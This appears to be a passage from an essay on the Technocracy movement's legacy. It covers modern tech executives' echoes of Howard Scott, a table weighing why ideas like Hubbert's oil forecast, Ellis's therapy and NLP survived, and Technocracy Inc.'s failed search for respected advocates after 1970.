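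The Brooklyn Rail argues that today's technology executives have revived Technocracy's ideas, though it grants that they may never have heard of the movement. One of its examples is the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who imagines loyal citizens of a new technological state dressed in matching grey, like Howard Scott's followers. Srinivasan probably got the colour from Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2014 of a "Grey Tribe" of mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts who belonged to neither side of American politics. Srinivasan also calls his supporters Grays. Executives could have come to believe that engineers know best from many recent sources, including their own success.

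### Why these ideas lasted

One explanation is that an idea survived if someone with standing in another field took it up, dropped the founder's vocabulary and made it possible to check or use. The technological fix can't test this, because it may not have come from Scott. The other cases fit unevenly:

| What lasted | Did its promoter have standing elsewhere? | Did the vocabulary go? | Can people test it? |
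|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis's therapy | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in trials |
| Hubbert's oil forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes, against production figures |
| Media ecology | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| The map slogan | Yes | All but one phrase | No |
| Van Vogt's novels | Yes, in science fiction | No | No |
| NLP | Very little | No | Yes, and a well-known claim failed |

Ellis and Hubbert fit the explanation completely. The other cases suggest that an idea can last without passing any test if people find it useful or entertaining. NLP's trainers needed customers, and people enjoyed the courses despite failed experiments. Testing helps more in judging which of these ideas deserve trust than in explaining which ones survived.

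A list of survivors also leaves out ideas that had the same advantages and disappeared. Walter Rautenstrauch, a Columbia professor, continued the energy survey without Scott, and others could have checked its figures, but it left little trace. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave the Senate his estimates of national income, which added up the country's output in dollars. Governments wanted to know how far production had fallen and whether it was recovering, and Kuznets's method measured this in units they already used for taxes and budgets.

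After Scott's death in 1970, Technocracy Inc. wrote to dozens of public figures, including Isaac Asimov and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, in search of respected advocates. Few replied. Hardin answered that people could not escape problems of scarcity by the "worship of technology". Technocracy Inc. was asking busy people to adopt a complete system they did not need, whereas Ellis and Postman had gone looking for ideas to use in their own work.
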